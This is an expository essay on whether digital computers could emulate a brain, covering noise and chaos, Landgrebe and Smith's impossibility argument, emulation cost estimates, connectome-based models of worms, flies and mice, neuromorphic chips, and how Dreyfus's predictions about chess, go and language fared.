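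$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

*C* is the greatest number of bits per second that a receiver can get from the signal with an error rate as low as desired. *B* is the range of frequencies, and *S*/*N* is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. The formula assumes a limit on the signal's average power and noise of a standard random kind. For a range of 1,000 cycles per second and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, it gives 1,000 × log<sub>2</sub>(101), or about 6,700 bits per second. With 2,000 samples a second, this is 3.3 bits per sample, enough to distinguish about ten levels. Cutting the noise power to a hundredth only doubles the capacity, to about 13,300 bits per second, and the capacity would be infinite only if there were no noise.

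A simulation has to store voltages with more digits than the signal can convey, so that the rounding errors of many small steps do not add up. Ten levels would not be enough. If the program for the membrane rounded each result to the nearest millivolt and took steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the first step would add 0.05 millivolts, which rounds to zero, and the voltage would never rise. Ordinary computers carry about sixteen significant digits, which is ample for a calculation like this one.

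### Chaos

In some systems small errors grow whatever the programmer does. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted another look at part of a simulated weather forecast, so he restarted his program from the numbers on an earlier printout. The computer had stored 0.506127, but the printout rounded it to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month all resemblance disappeared. Mathematicians call a system chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow in this way.

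A single line of arithmetic can produce chaos. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the next numbers are 0.84 and about 0.54. Starting from 0.301 gives almost the same numbers at first, but after eight steps the first sequence has reached 0.45 and the second 0.72. On average the error doubles at each step, so each extra decimal place of accuracy at the start keeps the sequence accurate for only three or four more steps. A computer that works to sixteen digits can no longer follow the true sequence after about fifty steps.

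The two sequences are still statistically alike. From almost any starting point, one third of the numbers in the true sequence fall below 0.25 in the long run, and the computer gets this fraction right even after its numbers have stopped matching the true ones. Weather simulations are similar. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day two months ahead, but a good program still produces typical storms in the usual places.

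The brain may well be chaotic, since a single extra spike in a rat's cortex sets off many others. If disturbances generally spread like this, a digital simulation of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the person. But two perfect copies of the brain would also soon differ from each other, because their ion channels would open and close at different moments. The simulation would not predict the person's behavior, but it may still respond as intelligently as the person, because there is usually more than one way to cope with a situation.

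A digital simulation would probably preserve the brain's typical behaviour, but this is not guaranteed. In 1987 Stephen Hammel, James Yorke and Celso Grebogi proved that, for some simple chaotic systems, the computed course usually stays close for a long time to a true course that began from a slightly different point. Nobody has proved this for anything as complicated as a brain. A mistake in the equations is more dangerous than a rounding error. If a simulation makes the inhibitory synapses, which keep other neurons from firing, a little too weak, the simulated brain might have a seizure that the real one would not, and shorter time steps would not prevent it.

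### Networks with infinitely precise connections

A digital computer can only approximate the continuous systems discussed so far, though it can do so as closely as necessary. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described idealised neural networks that can compute things that no digital computer can. The networks have a fixed number of units, and their connection strengths can be any real numbers. If the strengths are ordinary fractions, the networks can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. They can compute more only if some strengths have endless digits that no program could generate.

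The extra power comes from information in those digits, which could include the answer to an uncomputable problem, such as which programs eventually stop. Suppose someone numbers all the programs and sets one connection strength to a binary fraction whose *n*th digit is 1 if program *n* stops and 0 if it does not. A network can read out the digits one at a time. If the number begins 0.1011, doubling it gives 1.011, which is above 1, so the first digit is 1. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.011, and doubling that gives 0.11, which is below 1, so the second digit is 0. The network can find the answer for any program if it continues long enough. The logician Martin Davis objected that such a network gives out uncomputable information only because somebody has put it in, and nobody can find the right number.

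Even if a brain happened to contain such a number, noise would keep it from using more than the first few digits. If a voltage can vary over 100 millivolts and the noise is 0.19 millivolts, about 500 levels are distinguishable, or nine binary digits. Averaging repeated readings helps, but each additional binary digit requires four times as many readings. At one independent reading per millisecond, twenty more digits would take about 35 years, and the voltage would have to stay constant throughout.

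In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a general result of this kind for analog networks that work in time steps and must give the right answer with a reliability above some fixed level. A very common kind of noise, however weak, reduces such a network to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. A digital computer with enough memory can do everything a finite automaton does. The theorem does not specify how much memory is enough, and a network of many neurons could have an enormous number of distinguishable states. But it removes the reason for thinking that continuous quantities give a noisy brain a power that digital machines lack.

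### Continuous equations with uncomputable solutions

A program also cannot solve every equation that physicists might write down. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an uncomputable solution to the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, which describes sound in still air. Suppose that a wave starts at rest and has the same height *f*(*r*) at every point at a distance *r* from the centre. If it travels one unit of distance per unit of time, its height at the centre at time *t* is

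$$f(t) + t\,f'(t)$$

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The later height therefore depends on the slope of the original wave, and there are functions that a computer can calculate although it cannot calculate their slope.

One way to make such a function is to add tiny ripples to a smooth curve, one for every computer program that eventually stops. The longer a program runs before it stops, the lower and narrower its ripple. To calculate the height of the curve to a given accuracy, a computer can run the programs for a limited time and ignore any ripples too low to matter. It can't ignore them when calculating the slope, because low ripples are just as steep as high ones. To be sure of the slope, it would have to find out which programs never stop.

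The result is correct, but it depends on ripples of unlimited fineness. Air is made of molecules and cannot have ripples much smaller than the distance between them. A microphone also averages the pressure over a small area and a short time, which smooths out the fine ripples. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that the later wave is computable if the measure of accuracy also takes account of the waves' steepness. They concluded that the example probably does not help anyone build a device that can compute what a Turing machine cannot.

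Neurons seem even less likely to produce such an effect. Voltage spreads along a dendrite roughly as heat spreads along a metal bar, so sharp ripples fade. The solutions to the heat equation are computable when the starting temperatures are. To show that a digital computer cannot simulate a brain, someone would have to find uncomputable behaviour that survives noise and smoothing, or new physics of the kind that Penrose expects.

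### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, do not rely on exotic physics. Jobst Landgrebe runs an artificial intelligence company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They accept that the brain obeys the known laws of physics, but deny that anybody can use those laws to work out what it will do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

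1. The only way to engineer a machine with general intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. A machine with general intelligence is therefore impossible.

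Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" to mean that a solution cannot exist for mathematical reasons, as with a program that would determine whether any program stops. They do not mean that the technology is lacking, as it is for fusion power stations, or that a law of physics forbids it. They apply this conclusion to any software that anyone might invent, and hold that engineers will never match even a crow's general intelligence. They agree with Dreyfus about programs based on logic, but say that he argued from Heidegger's philosophy, while they argue from the mathematics of complex systems.

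In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) lists the seven features that make a system complex in their sense. Its parts and their types change over time. The parts interact differently depending on what they are. Several physical forces act at once. Averages over all its possible states do not predict its course. It draws energy from outside, so it does not settle into equilibrium. The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting. Finally, it is chaotic.

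Most of these features prevent mathematicians from finding a formula for the system's future, but a simulation does not need one. There is no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, and such motion can be chaotic. Yet Jonathan Simon points out that NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples back. An outside supply of energy does not prevent simulation either, since the current in the membrane example comes from outside. If a brain grows a new synapse, a program can add it to a list. The programmer needs to know when synapses grow, which requires serious knowledge of biology, but mathematics does not rule out acquiring it.

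Chaos is a better reason for pessimism, and Landgrebe and Smith give it considerable weight. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they write that even an approximation is bound to fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of a forecast, but it counts against an emulation only if the emulation has to forecast what one particular brain will do, as their second premise implies. Rapaport asks why a machine would need to predict a conversation to take part in one. There is also no generic brain to copy, and he argues that a machine has general intelligence if its abilities fall anywhere within the human range.

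Landgrebe and Smith's favourite simple example is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. According to Rapaport, they claim that nobody can model it in a way that lets us compute its flows. This is wrong as a general claim. In 1987 John Kim, Parviz Moin and Robert Moser computed a turbulent flow between two flat plates by solving the equations of fluid motion at about four million points. They could not predict individual swirls in a real channel, but many of the averages they calculated agreed well with measurements. Computing power limits how far this method can go. Simulating the flow around a whole airliner would take far too much, so engineers use rougher models.

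Landgrebe and Smith also argue, without relying on examples, that every program is a system of simple logical operations and so can properly model only another system of that kind. Jonathan Simon replies that this confuses the properties of a model with those of the thing it models. A program that works in discrete steps can calculate the currents in a resistor circuit, even though the circuit itself doesn't work in discrete steps.

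Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving it mathematically. He distinguishes the claim that no known method can model complex systems from the claim that no method could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but mostly provide evidence for the first. They say that a solution would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg did not expect one. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, though their descendants invented it. Landgrebe and Smith also remark that the standard neuroscience textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. This is weak evidence too, because Hodgkin and Huxley's equations have been available since 1952, whether or not students have to learn them.

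Rapaport is less fair when he says that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect copy of the brain. He compares this to demanding that self-driving cars never crash, when they need only have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Some of Landgrebe and Smith's remarks invite this reading, such as their call for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. But under the definition that Jonathan Simon quotes, a model is "adequate" if its errors do not matter for its purpose, so an approximation can be adequate. The real disagreement is about whether anyone can build a good enough approximation of the brain. Rapaport shows only that Landgrebe and Smith have not ruled this out. He also suggests that leaving out detail may even help, just as a balloonist flies better without calculating the path of every atom in the balloon.

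He also rejects their first premise, since he denies that the goal is to build another brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument in the second edition of their book and add a chapter on the limits of physics. They also extend the argument to large language models, the neural networks behind programs such as ChatGPT, and discuss the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true, a distinction important to Dreyfus.

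If Rapaport is right that they have shown at most a practical limit, their case against emulation is similar to the one Dreyfus made in 1965.

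## What simulating a brain would cost and how far it has come

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that nobody could simulate a brain in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take too long. He gave no figures. His claim about the equations was a little too sweeping, because Hodgkin and Huxley had published equations for the squid axon in 1952, though nobody had anything comparable for a synapse that changes as an animal learns. His claim about time may hold for a program that uses quantum mechanics to follow every electron, but chemists usually describe a reaction by how fast the concentrations change, and a computer of 1965 could solve such an equation in moments.

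### Bremermann's limit

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus added an argument from physics. The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed in 1962 that no data processing system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second per gram of its mass. Dreyfus inferred that the laws of physics might rule out a simulation of the brain, though he did not work out how many bits such a simulation would need to process.

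Bremermann's reasoning is short. A computer represents information by physical states that differ in energy, and it cannot use more energy than its own mass contains, which is *mc*<sup>2</sup>. According to quantum mechanics, a device that has to tell two energies apart within a short time Δ*t* can do so only if they differ by at least about *h*/Δ*t*, where *h* is Planck's constant. For one gram, the greatest number of bits per second is therefore about

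$$\frac{mc^2}{h} = \frac{10^{-3} \times (3 \times 10^{8})^2}{6.6 \times 10^{-34}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{47}$$

Bremermann rounded this up and called the result a conjecture. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used a more careful method and got a similar figure, about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second for a kilogram of matter.

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so Bremermann's limit allows a computer of the same mass to process nearly 3 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second. The most demanding brain simulation whose computing needs anyone has seriously estimated would follow every molecule and require about 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second. A single multiplication moves a couple of hundred bits in and out of the arithmetic unit, but even at 1,000 bits per operation, the simulation would need 10<sup>46</sup> bits per second, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit.

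In the passage that Dreyfus quotes, Bremermann was instead warning people who hoped that faster computers would solve problems in theorem proving and pattern recognition, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially. A picture made of 100 × 100 black or white cells has about 10<sup>3,000</sup> possible patterns, and each further cell doubles the number. By his limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth could process only about 4 × 10<sup>91</sup> bits in a billion years, so it could never go through all the patterns, or all possible games of chess.

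A brain simulation calculates what one network does rather than searching through possibilities, so the number of operations is roughly the number of connections times the number of time steps times the operations per connection at each step. With 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 1,000 steps a second and one operation per connection at each step, a second of activity takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The total grows in proportion to the time simulated, so eighty years would take about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Bremermann's limit therefore does not rule out simulating a brain, though it is a good argument against exhaustive search, which Dreyfus also opposed.

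### Estimates by level of detail

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends mostly on how much detail the simulation includes. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated it for different levels of detail in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The table gives their figures for simulating a human brain at its natural speed. The last column adds the electrical power each simulation would draw at about 70 billion operations per second per watt, which the most efficient supercomputers reached in 2025.

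| Level of detail | What the program keeps track of | Operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10<sup>18</sup> | 14 megawatts |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and similar quantities in 10<sup>15</sup> pieces of neurons | 10<sup>22</sup> | 140 gigawatts |
| Metabolome | 100 chemicals in each of 10<sup>16</sup> compartments | 10<sup>25</sup> | 140 terawatts |
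| Proteome | 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each compartment | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,400 terawatts |
| Single molecules | The position and velocity of 10<sup>25</sup> molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> watts |

A large data centre can supply 14 megawatts, while 140 gigawatts would take well over a hundred big power stations. People use energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts, so a simulation that included the brain's main chemicals would need seven times as much power as the whole world uses. The molecular simulation would need the output of more than 300,000 suns. Bremermann's limit permits all of these simulations, so falling within a limit of that kind is little evidence that people could supply the power.

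Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted expected a spiking network to be enough to emulate a human brain, perhaps with some membrane states and chemical concentrations added. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models are enough, it should be possible to emulate a human brain before the middle of this century.

Extrapolating from the price of supercomputers, they expected a machine capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second to cost $1 million by 2019. The first machine to reach that speed on the standard test, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, arrived in 2022 and cost about $600 million. Their more cautious forecast, based on the price of ordinary computers, gave 2042 for a $1 million machine and about 2023 for a $1 billion one, and the 2023 date was nearly right.

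Other people's estimates, collected by Sandberg and Bostrom, range from 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, which Ralph Merkle got by scaling up the work done by the retina, to 10<sup>28</sup>, which Jack Tuszynski got by assuming that protein tubes inside the cells switch states every nanosecond. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, whether or not the program copied one. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10 percent.

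### How much computation a neuron needs

Much of this uncertainty comes from how to model a single neuron. The simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Eugene Izhikevich calculated in 2004 that a computer needs about five operations to simulate a millisecond of this model, compared with about 1,200 for Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. A realistic model also includes the neuron's branches, and the program may have to solve Hodgkin and Huxley's equations separately for thousands of sections of the neuron.

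In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London trained networks to imitate a detailed model of a rat neuron. Carlsmith estimated that running one took about ten million operations per millisecond, which would make 10<sup>21</sup> per second for a human brain. That figure is only an upper limit, because a smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well. In work published in 2024, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed model with a unit that, like a neuron, has slowly fading internal memories. It needed fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had used millions. If each number takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, 86 billion such units need less than 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, close to the figure for a spiking network.

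This result is encouraging for brain simulation because it means a program may reproduce what a complicated cell does without calculating everything that happens inside it. But both groups reproduced the model's responses only over short periods, and without the chemical changes by which real neurons learn.

### What an emulation needs

Besides a fast enough computer, researchers need several things to emulate a brain: a map of its wiring, the properties of each cell and synapse, a mathematical model of how these produce activity, and measurements to test the result against. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, require the model to behave like the original from the same internal causes. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well but, if asked about a childhood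 event that the diary leaves out, would probably invent an answer.

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People correct the software's mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and mapping the 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion, but mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

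The missing data are the properties of cells and synapses. An electron microscope shows where two neurons touch but very little about which receptors and channels they have, and these determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a cell fires. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, therefore treats scanning a brain and working out how its parts function ("functionalization") as two largely independent problems.

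Recordings from living brains can supply some of the information the scan lacks, but nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal. Passive recordings also cannot always show how much each neuron affects another. Suppose that neurons B and C always fire together and that both connect to D, whose voltage then rises by 10 millivolts. The recording fits equally well whether B and C contribute 5 millivolts each or B contributes all 10. To find out which is right, someone has to silence B and measure how D responds.

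The best methods record from about a million neurons at once in a mouse, or roughly 1 percent of the brain, and physical limits may make it impossible to record from every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to measure the wiring, chemistry and activity of the same individual worms, fish and flies, and to use the data to learn how a neuron's structure determines what it does. Researchers could then infer the behaviour of mammalian neurons from scans alone. Nobody yet knows how to do this or which biological details to include.

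### Worms, fish and flies

Knowing the wiring of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, has not been enough to reproduce all its behaviour. John White and colleagues published the wiring in 1986 after some fifteen years of work, combining slices from several worms, and researchers have since mapped about ten more individuals. The OpenWorm project began in 2011 to simulate the whole animal. Its program can make a simulated body crawl, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals run only from the neurons to the body, and the project had to use data from other species for many properties of the worm's ion channels. In 2024 a Chinese project, BAAIWorm, connected brain, body and surroundings in both directions and reproduced the worm's zigzag path towards food. None of these programs comes near the full range of what a worm does, which includes learning to avoid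 harmful smells.

A worm's brain is hard to simulate partly because its neurons do not signal only through their wired connections. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what one would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. Wiring diagrams leave out these chemicals, and the worm has genes for more than 300 of them.

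Wiring has predicted more in the young zebrafish. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady, and put their 75,000 synapses into a very simple model. Using the wiring of one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, measured in twenty other fish. Another group recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish, roughly once a second for two hours, and trained networks to predict the activity. The predictions were better one step ahead than further ahead. The same group is now mapping that fish's wiring, which will give modellers the structure and activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain from one individual.

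The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete, corrected wiring map of the adult brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model of the brain. They gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire properties, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used each neuron's likely transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that extends the proboscis fired, as it does in a hungry fly. They tested further predictions about feeding and grooming on living flies, and about nine in ten held up. The model predicted this well even though it treats all neurons as identical, which suggests that some reflexes depend mainly on how neurons are connected.

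Publicity has described models of this kind, when joined to a simulated body, as "uploaded" flies. The wiring comes from a real fly, but the neurons in Shiu's model do not fire until somebody stimulates them, its connections never change, and it leaves out the chemicals that make a fly hungry or sleepy. A realistic walk on the screen is also weak evidence for the brain model if separate software, written or trained for the purpose, moves the legs. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, rated existing brain models on ten dimensions and found that none scored highly on all of them.

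### Mice and human beings

In mammals, wiring maps cover only small pieces of the brain. In 2025 a large American collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people had corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these cells while the mouse watched videos. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its neurons.

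Programmers can simulate much larger networks if they fill in the wiring by statistical rules. The table shows how long three of the largest simulations took to calculate one second of activity.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, K computer, Japan, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10 trillion | 40 minutes |
| Human-sized network, Fudan University, China, 2024 | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 1 to 2 minutes |
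| Mouse cortex, Fugaku computer, Japan, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 seconds |

The mouse cortex is the smallest of these networks, but its neurons are the most detailed, each with several compartments and realistic ion channels. All three simulations are tests of computing rather than copies of any brain. The Fudan group, for instance, estimated the connections between regions from brain scans that cannot show single neurons. There is no reason to expect a network of 86 billion neurons to be intelligent if its connections are wrong, just as the right number of transistors does not make a computer unless they are wired correctly.

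Memory and communication now limit simulations of simple neuron models more than raw speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain then needs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can perform, but the 1 to 2 terabytes of memory required are more than it has. Spreading the network over several processors provides enough memory, but each spike may then have to reach thousands of neurons on different chips.

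If simulating a human neuron took as much computation and memory as simulating a mouse neuron, a human brain would need up to 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and 2.6 million gigabytes of memory, about as much memory as 9,000 of the largest graphics processors have. Companies already train neural networks on bigger clusters than that. Dreyfus's 1965 claim about computing time therefore now looks wrong, at least for simple neuron models. His remark that nobody knew the equations is still partly right. Researchers now have good equations for many kinds of neuron, but they do not know the parameter values for most cells in any particular brain.

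### Whether the brain's efficiency depends on its material

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) gives a reason why better data might not help. She accepts for the sake of argument that a digital computer could reproduce the brain in principle, and asks whether this would be feasible in practice. She calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description of it accounts for everything the system is known to do and can feasibly be run on a fundamentally different material. An ordinary computer program easily meets both conditions, since it would work just as well on another kind of chip.

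Chirimuuta thinks that every description of the brain is either incomplete or impractical to simulate. Artificial neural networks are practical to run, but they leave out the chemical signalling on which learning depends. A description that included every relevant molecule would be complete but would take far too much computation. Much of the brain's signalling consists of reactions that depend on the shapes of particular proteins, and the most efficient way to get the effects of those reactions may be to use the same proteins.

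She argues from evolution that there is probably no simpler model between these extremes. She gives the example of a person signalling with one arm, who conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count. The same arm conveys four bits if the receiver can tell sixteen angles apart. A digital computer is like the signaller with only two positions. It uses two ranges of voltage in each component and spends further energy, on fans for example, to stop the material's other properties from interfering. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have favoured those that used every helpful property of their cells, whether or not this made them easy to copy in silicon.

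The energy figures partly support this argument. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, and Chirimuuta compares it with a computing cluster that draws about 2 megawatts, nearly 120,000 times as much. If a simulation has to track a hundred chemicals in every compartment, as at the metabolome level in the table of estimates, she is plainly right that present machines could not run it at natural speed.

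But the argument from evolution shows only that a digital copy would be less efficient than a brain, and feasibility depends on how much less. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a copy that used a thousand times the brain's power would cost less than $2 an hour in electricity, which would be cheaper than most human labour. A copy that used a million times the brain's power would cost $1,700 an hour and make sense only for very unusual work. At a trillion times, it would use nearly as much energy as the world does. Chirimuuta acknowledges that nobody has yet calculated which of these cases is closest to the truth.

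The evidence on how much detail a model can omit is mixed. Randi's worm experiments support her view, because chemicals that spread outside the synapses changed the results. Shiu's fly model and Spieler's compact neuron model count against it, as does a study she cites by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, in which a very simplified model of mouse visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Even when a brain uses a molecular process, a model may not need all its details. For example, if a synapse responds to the concentration of calcium, a program can store that concentration as one number without tracking each calcium atom.

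### Brain-like hardware

Engineers can also reduce the resources a simulation needs by building chips that work more like brains. In the resistor circuit that finds the shortest road, the currents add up at each junction without anybody calculating the sum. Analog chips for neural networks use the same effect. Each input is a voltage and each connection strength is a conductance, the inverse of a resistance, so the current through a connection is the product of the two. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts across conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens drive currents of 0.6 and 0.4 microamperes, which join to make 1.0 microampere.

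In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described a chip with 35 million such conductances that could recognise speech. It performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, over a hundred times as many as the supercomputers used for the table of estimates. Part of that advantage comes from using imprecise numbers, which also makes digital chips more efficient. The BrainScaleS project at Heidelberg builds analog circuits whose voltages directly follow a neuron's equations, about a thousand times faster than in a living cell.

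Other brain-like chips are digital, but save energy by doing work only when a neuron fires. In 2024 Intel built Hala Point, a system of such chips with room for 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses, and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. If a human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, which is a low estimate, it would take about 780 of these systems to hold them all. Together they would draw up to 2 megawatts, still about 120,000 times the brain's power.

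These machines show that silicon can reproduce some of the brain's efficiency. Chirimuuta replies that nearly all of them copy only the brain's electrical spikes and leave out its chemistry, so they are efficient at doing a small part of what a brain does. She expects that a machine with all human abilities would have to be made of something like living tissue. Researchers have begun to compute with living tissue on a tiny scale. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected about 800,000 living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong, and the cells got somewhat better at returning the ball.

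If she is right, people might still build something intelligent from unusual materials, as Dreyfus also allowed. Her argument, like his, is about machines that reproduce human intelligence by copying the brain. She allows that neural networks on digital hardware may already have an "alien" form of intelligence, which would not depend on how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron.

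## What digital machines have since done

Nobody has yet copied a human brain in a computer, so digital machines have had to match people by other methods. In 1965 Dreyfus called non-formal activity, which includes ordinary language, varied patterns and ill-structured problems, "totally intractable" for digital computers. In a footnote about machines that might one day manage it, he wrote, "We contend that such machines could not be digital computers." He expected only slight progress in complex formal activities such as chess and go.

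Dreyfus's optimistic predictions about computers came true. Computers have long been able to memorise lists and read typed pages. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues finished a calculation, begun in 1989, which proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Dreyfus's pessimistic predictions were much less accurate.

### Chess and go

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, wrote Mac Hack, the chess program that beat Dreyfus in 1967. It used about fifty rules of thumb to pick plausible moves. In tournaments it usually considered up to 15 moves for itself, 15 replies to each, and then 9, 9 and 7 moves at the next three turns, which makes at most about 128,000 lines of play. In its first tournament against people, early in 1967, it lost four games and drew one.

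Papert arranged the game with Dreyfus later that year. Simon described it to Pamela McCorduck for her history *Machines Who Think*. Dreyfus was losing when he found a way to threaten the program's queen. The program kept checking his king until it could force an exchange of queens, and then mated him in the middle of the board. Dreyfus was a weak player, so his defeat proved little about what computers could eventually do. But it did show that he had been wrong two years earlier to think heuristic chess programs had stagnated.

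Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its special chips examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them on about 8,000 features. Dreyfus had argued that a program must leave out some lines of play to finish in time, and that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He also thought that any really good definition of danger to a piece would become circular. Deep Blue could use a cruder definition because it looked further ahead. If a piece was in danger for some subtle reason, the search usually reached a position where the piece had been captured. Deep Blue therefore refuted the prediction about chess by counting out moves according to explicit rules, the method Dreyfus had expected to fail.

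Dreyfus's proposal that people and computers play chess as partners worked well for a time. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can add very little.

Go is harder to search, because a player often has about 250 legal moves, and nobody had found good explicit rules for judging a position. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks instead. One network learned to predict strong players' next moves from 30 million positions in their games, and another estimated which side would win. AlphaGo then searched mainly the lines of play the networks rated highly. In its first match against a professional, in 2015, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world,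 four games to one.

AlphaGo runs entirely on digital computers, but its method is close to the one Dreyfus described in human chess players. A network processes the whole board at once and picks out a few promising moves, though nobody has listed what makes them promising. A search then works out the consequences of those moves.

People can still win some games. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a go program stronger than any human player. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. KataGo probably fails to defend these rings because they rarely came up in its training. This is a failure to generalise, which Dreyfus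 came to think was the main problem with neural networks.

### Language, varied patterns and ill-structured problems

Dreyfus considered translation the field's clearest failure. People now use machine translation every day, and the best systems have become hard to test. Tom Kocmi and colleagues gave their report on the main translation contest of 2025 the subtitle *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. They compared 60 systems on passages chosen for their difficulty. Languages with little written text, such as Maasai, remain much harder for these systems than English or Chinese.

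Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is now too famous to be a fair test, because programs train on text that explains it. Hector Levesque and colleagues devised many sentences with the same kind of difficulty, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to, and a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to notice. By 2020, neural networks were getting more than 90 percent of the original sentences right.

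Conversation requires more than understanding single sentences. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. People took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had been instructed to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction. The test is short, but it still requires much of the tolerance for vague and incomplete language that Dreyfus thought digital computers lacked.

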